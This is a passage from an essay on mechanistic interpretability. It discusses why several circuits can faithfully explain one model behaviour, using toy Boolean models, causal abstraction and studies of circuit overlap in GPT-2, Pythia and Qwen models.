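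The smallest circuit has the shortest description, but size has no particular causal significance. If a tie-break selected *a* as the mechanism in Model 1 and an engineer deleted it for that reason, *b* would still produce the behaviour.

All three rules also give the same verdicts on Model 2, where b stays off unless a fails. Testing {b} alone means removing a, which switches b on. {b} therefore counts as a faithful circuit, although b does nothing on an ordinary run.

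### Is one of them the real mechanism?

Chen, Jin and colleagues think much of the field assumes each ability has a unique, or nearly unique, circuit. They see this assumption in benchmarks that compare a method's circuit with one known answer, and in those that reward the smallest circuit that still does the task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call an ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs over the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, which is a stricter requirement than matching outputs.

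Realism in this sense doesn't imply that either {a} or {b} is the mechanism in Model 1. The network computes both a and b, so an explanation that leaves one out omits a step that occurs. Only the whole computation is unique, and it is too long to be a useful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best shorter version depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Someone who needs a safety guarantee, for instance, will want more precision than someone making a crude change to the model's behaviour. A realist can therefore think there is one fact about what the network does and still accept several good summaries of it.

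Pragmatists start with the purpose of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network. The researcher specifies which questions matter, how often they arise, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors.

Suppose we ask what happens to y in Model 1 on the clean prompt if we set a to 0, and what happens if we set b to 0. Only {a, b} gives the right answer to both questions. The paper uses the same model to make the general point that when several parts are each sufficient, requiring a smaller explanation doesn't single one out, but asking about more interventions can.

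A pragmatist can still hold that some faithful circuits are better than others. But two circuits can give the same answers to every question the researcher thought to ask and different answers to one that turns out to matter. Auditors usually face this risk because they don't know in advance which parts will fail or which inputs will arrive.

#### Moving to a more abstract level

If many circuits carry out one algorithm, perhaps the algorithm is the mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the relation between the two precise. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One mapping, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if

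$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention i. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Both Boolean models have a simple abstraction of this kind. If s is 1 when a or b is on, the algorithm is s = x and y = s, and setting a and b to 0 together corresponds to setting s to 0. Because the abstract model has only one intermediate step, we no longer have to choose between {a} and {b}, but we also lose the difference between a working part and a dormant one. The abstraction also remains valid if the group of components corresponding to s includes a part that affects nothing, so we can't use it to decide which components belong.

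A worse problem arises if the mappings can be as complicated as we like. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, any network that performs a task then implements *every* algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues aren't very troubled by this when the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour, since a researcher can still learn from a strange mapping how to control the network. They want stricter mappings when the explanation has to predict new cases. For example, a child might judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by deciding whether the items in each pair match, then comparing the two answers. If she does this, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows. A mapping contrived to fit only the original pictures gives no reason to expect that. Restricting mappings to linear ones, as most researchers do, may favour variables that the network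 itself can use.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare abstract mechanisms without first writing them down. They count two interpretations as equivalent if any model that implements one also implements the other. To test two models, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a model's hidden activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If they don't, the two models have high "congruity".

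On IOI, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found one kind of IOI circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models, and it shows that an abstract mechanism can be more specific than the behaviour. But Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found to decide which components they could safely alter. Their method compares mechanisms whose boundaries have already been drawn, so it can't justify those boundaries.

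### Specifying the phenomenon more closely

People who disagree about which components belong to a mechanism may be explaining different phenomena. One is that GPT-2 small names the indirect object, and another is that it still does so after damage. In Model 2, this distinction resolves the disagreement over the dormant part. Component a explains the behaviour on ordinary runs, but both a and b are needed to explain why the behaviour survives the loss of any one component.

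It works less well for Model 1. Both parts are on during ordinary runs, so restricting the phenomenon to those runs doesn't distinguish {a} from {b}. Requiring the behaviour to survive the loss of any one part does give a single answer, {a, b}. But if a third part also copied the input, any two of the three would meet that requirement, so there would be three minimal circuits instead of one.

The ambiguity disappears if the phenomenon is everything the model would do under *every* possible removal, with one fixed kind of ablation. If removing a part v ever changes the output, perhaps only after other parts have been removed, any matching circuit must include v, because a circuit without v can't reproduce that change. If removing v never changes the output, whatever else is missing, the circuit can leave v out. Exactly one smallest circuit therefore matches the model under all removals. It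 is {a, b} in both Boolean models and $v_1$ to $v_5$ in the XOR network.

This argument works only if a circuit must match the model exactly. In GPT-2 small, removing almost any head will change the logits slightly in some damaged state, so the unique circuit would be close to the whole model. Allowing some error makes the circuit smaller, but then several different circuits can pass again. In the earlier example, 100 heads each add 0.02 to the logit difference. If the permitted error is 0.50, a circuit can leave out any 25 of them, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> equally good circuits. These differ only in which small contributions they omit, so we can't learn anything deep about the mechanism from how many there are.

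The inputs need specifying as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines variants of single tasks, such as IOI sentences with different numbers of people. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In a task where Qwen2.5-7B must track which items go together, circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of the edges that appeared in either, but circuits for the first and eighth positions shared only 41%. "Naming the indirect object" may therefore cover several phenomena. Splitting it into narrower phenomena makes each circuit more accurate, but a circuit that covers only one sentence doesn't explain a general ability.

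The size of the components has a similar effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks shared most of their components even across unrelated tasks. Circuits of single neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks, but were far less consistent within a task.

Once a researcher has fixed the behaviour, the inputs, the parts, the ablation and the margin of error, they still have to use the criteria to establish which parts make a difference and what those parts do. Removals alone can't show what the parts do, because they can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to record b on an ordinary run.
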